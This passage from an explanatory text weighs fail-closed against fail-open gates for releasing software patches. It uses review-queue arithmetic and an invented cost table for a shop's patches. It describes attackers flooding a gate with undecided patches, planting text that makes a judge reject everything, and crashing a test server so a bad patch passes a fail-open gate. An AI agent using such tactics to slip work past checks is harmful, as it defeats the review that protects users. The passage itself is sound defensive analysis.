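An attacker who can't get bad work past a fail-closed gate may still be able to make it block good work, by overloading the test server or submitting many patches that the tests can't settle. Text aimed at a judge can do the same if it makes the judge reject or withhold everything.

The ownership rule prevents the simplest version, because an empty or unreadable patch is a FAIL and goes back to its author. The shop can extend the rule with a time limit. If the old code finishes the test suite in twelve minutes, the shop can require a patched version to finish within twenty-four on the same machine. A patch that makes the tests run forever then gets a FAIL instead of an UNKNOWN that someone has to investigate.

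The remaining UNKNOWNs all need the same reviewers' time. According to Wang, a slow check can keep up only if the arriving work takes less time than the checkers have. Suppose the shop's programmer has ten hours a week for reviews and needs half an hour for each patch, which is enough for 20. Five undecided patches a week take a quarter of that time. If an attacker adds 30 more each week, the queue grows by 15 patches a week, and good patches wait longer. Limiting reviews per source would protect the other sources, provided that the attacker can't pose as multiple sources.

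### Fail-closed or fail-open?

The opposite of a fail-closed gate is a fail-open one, which releases a candidate unless the gate returns FAIL. The two treat UNKNOWN differently, and the better choice depends on the harm from a wrong release and the harm from delay. If p is the chance that an undecided candidate is good, releasing it costs (1 − p) × the harm of a bad release on average, as in Chow's rule. Holding it costs p × the harm of delaying good work, if delaying a bad candidate does no harm. With some invented figures for the shop, the costs are:

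| Undecided patch | p | Harm of a bad release | Harm of delay | Cost of releasing | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spelling correction in the page footer | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| voucher repair in a quiet week | 0.80 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| voucher repair while customers are leaving | 0.80 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| the same, but an attacker can cause UNKNOWNs | 0.20 | 10 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

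Holding work can be riskier than releasing it. In the third row, the existing bug does so much damage that a patch with an 80% chance of being good is worth releasing. Delaying a security patch is similar, since the vulnerability stays open until the patch is released.

The last row shows the effect of an attacker. Past patches with an UNKNOWN verdict may have been good 80% of the time because the verdicts came from server crashes, which affect good and bad patches alike. Someone who can crash the server on purpose will do it when a bad patch is waiting, so p falls. The crash gets the patch through a fail-open gate but causes only a delay at a fail-closed one. A gate should therefore fail open only where the people and agents who submit work can't cause an UNKNOWN, or where a bad release would do little harm.

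Being able to reverse a release reduces that harm. Engineers can often roll back a change to a reprogrammable chip, as Wang points out, and the shop can withdraw a patch from its website. If it watches the new code closely and can withdraw it within the hour, the harm of a bad release might fall from 10 to 1. The expected harm of releasing would then be 0.8 even in the last row, less than the 1.2 for holding. But if the patch leaks card numbers during that hour, withdrawing it won't get them back.
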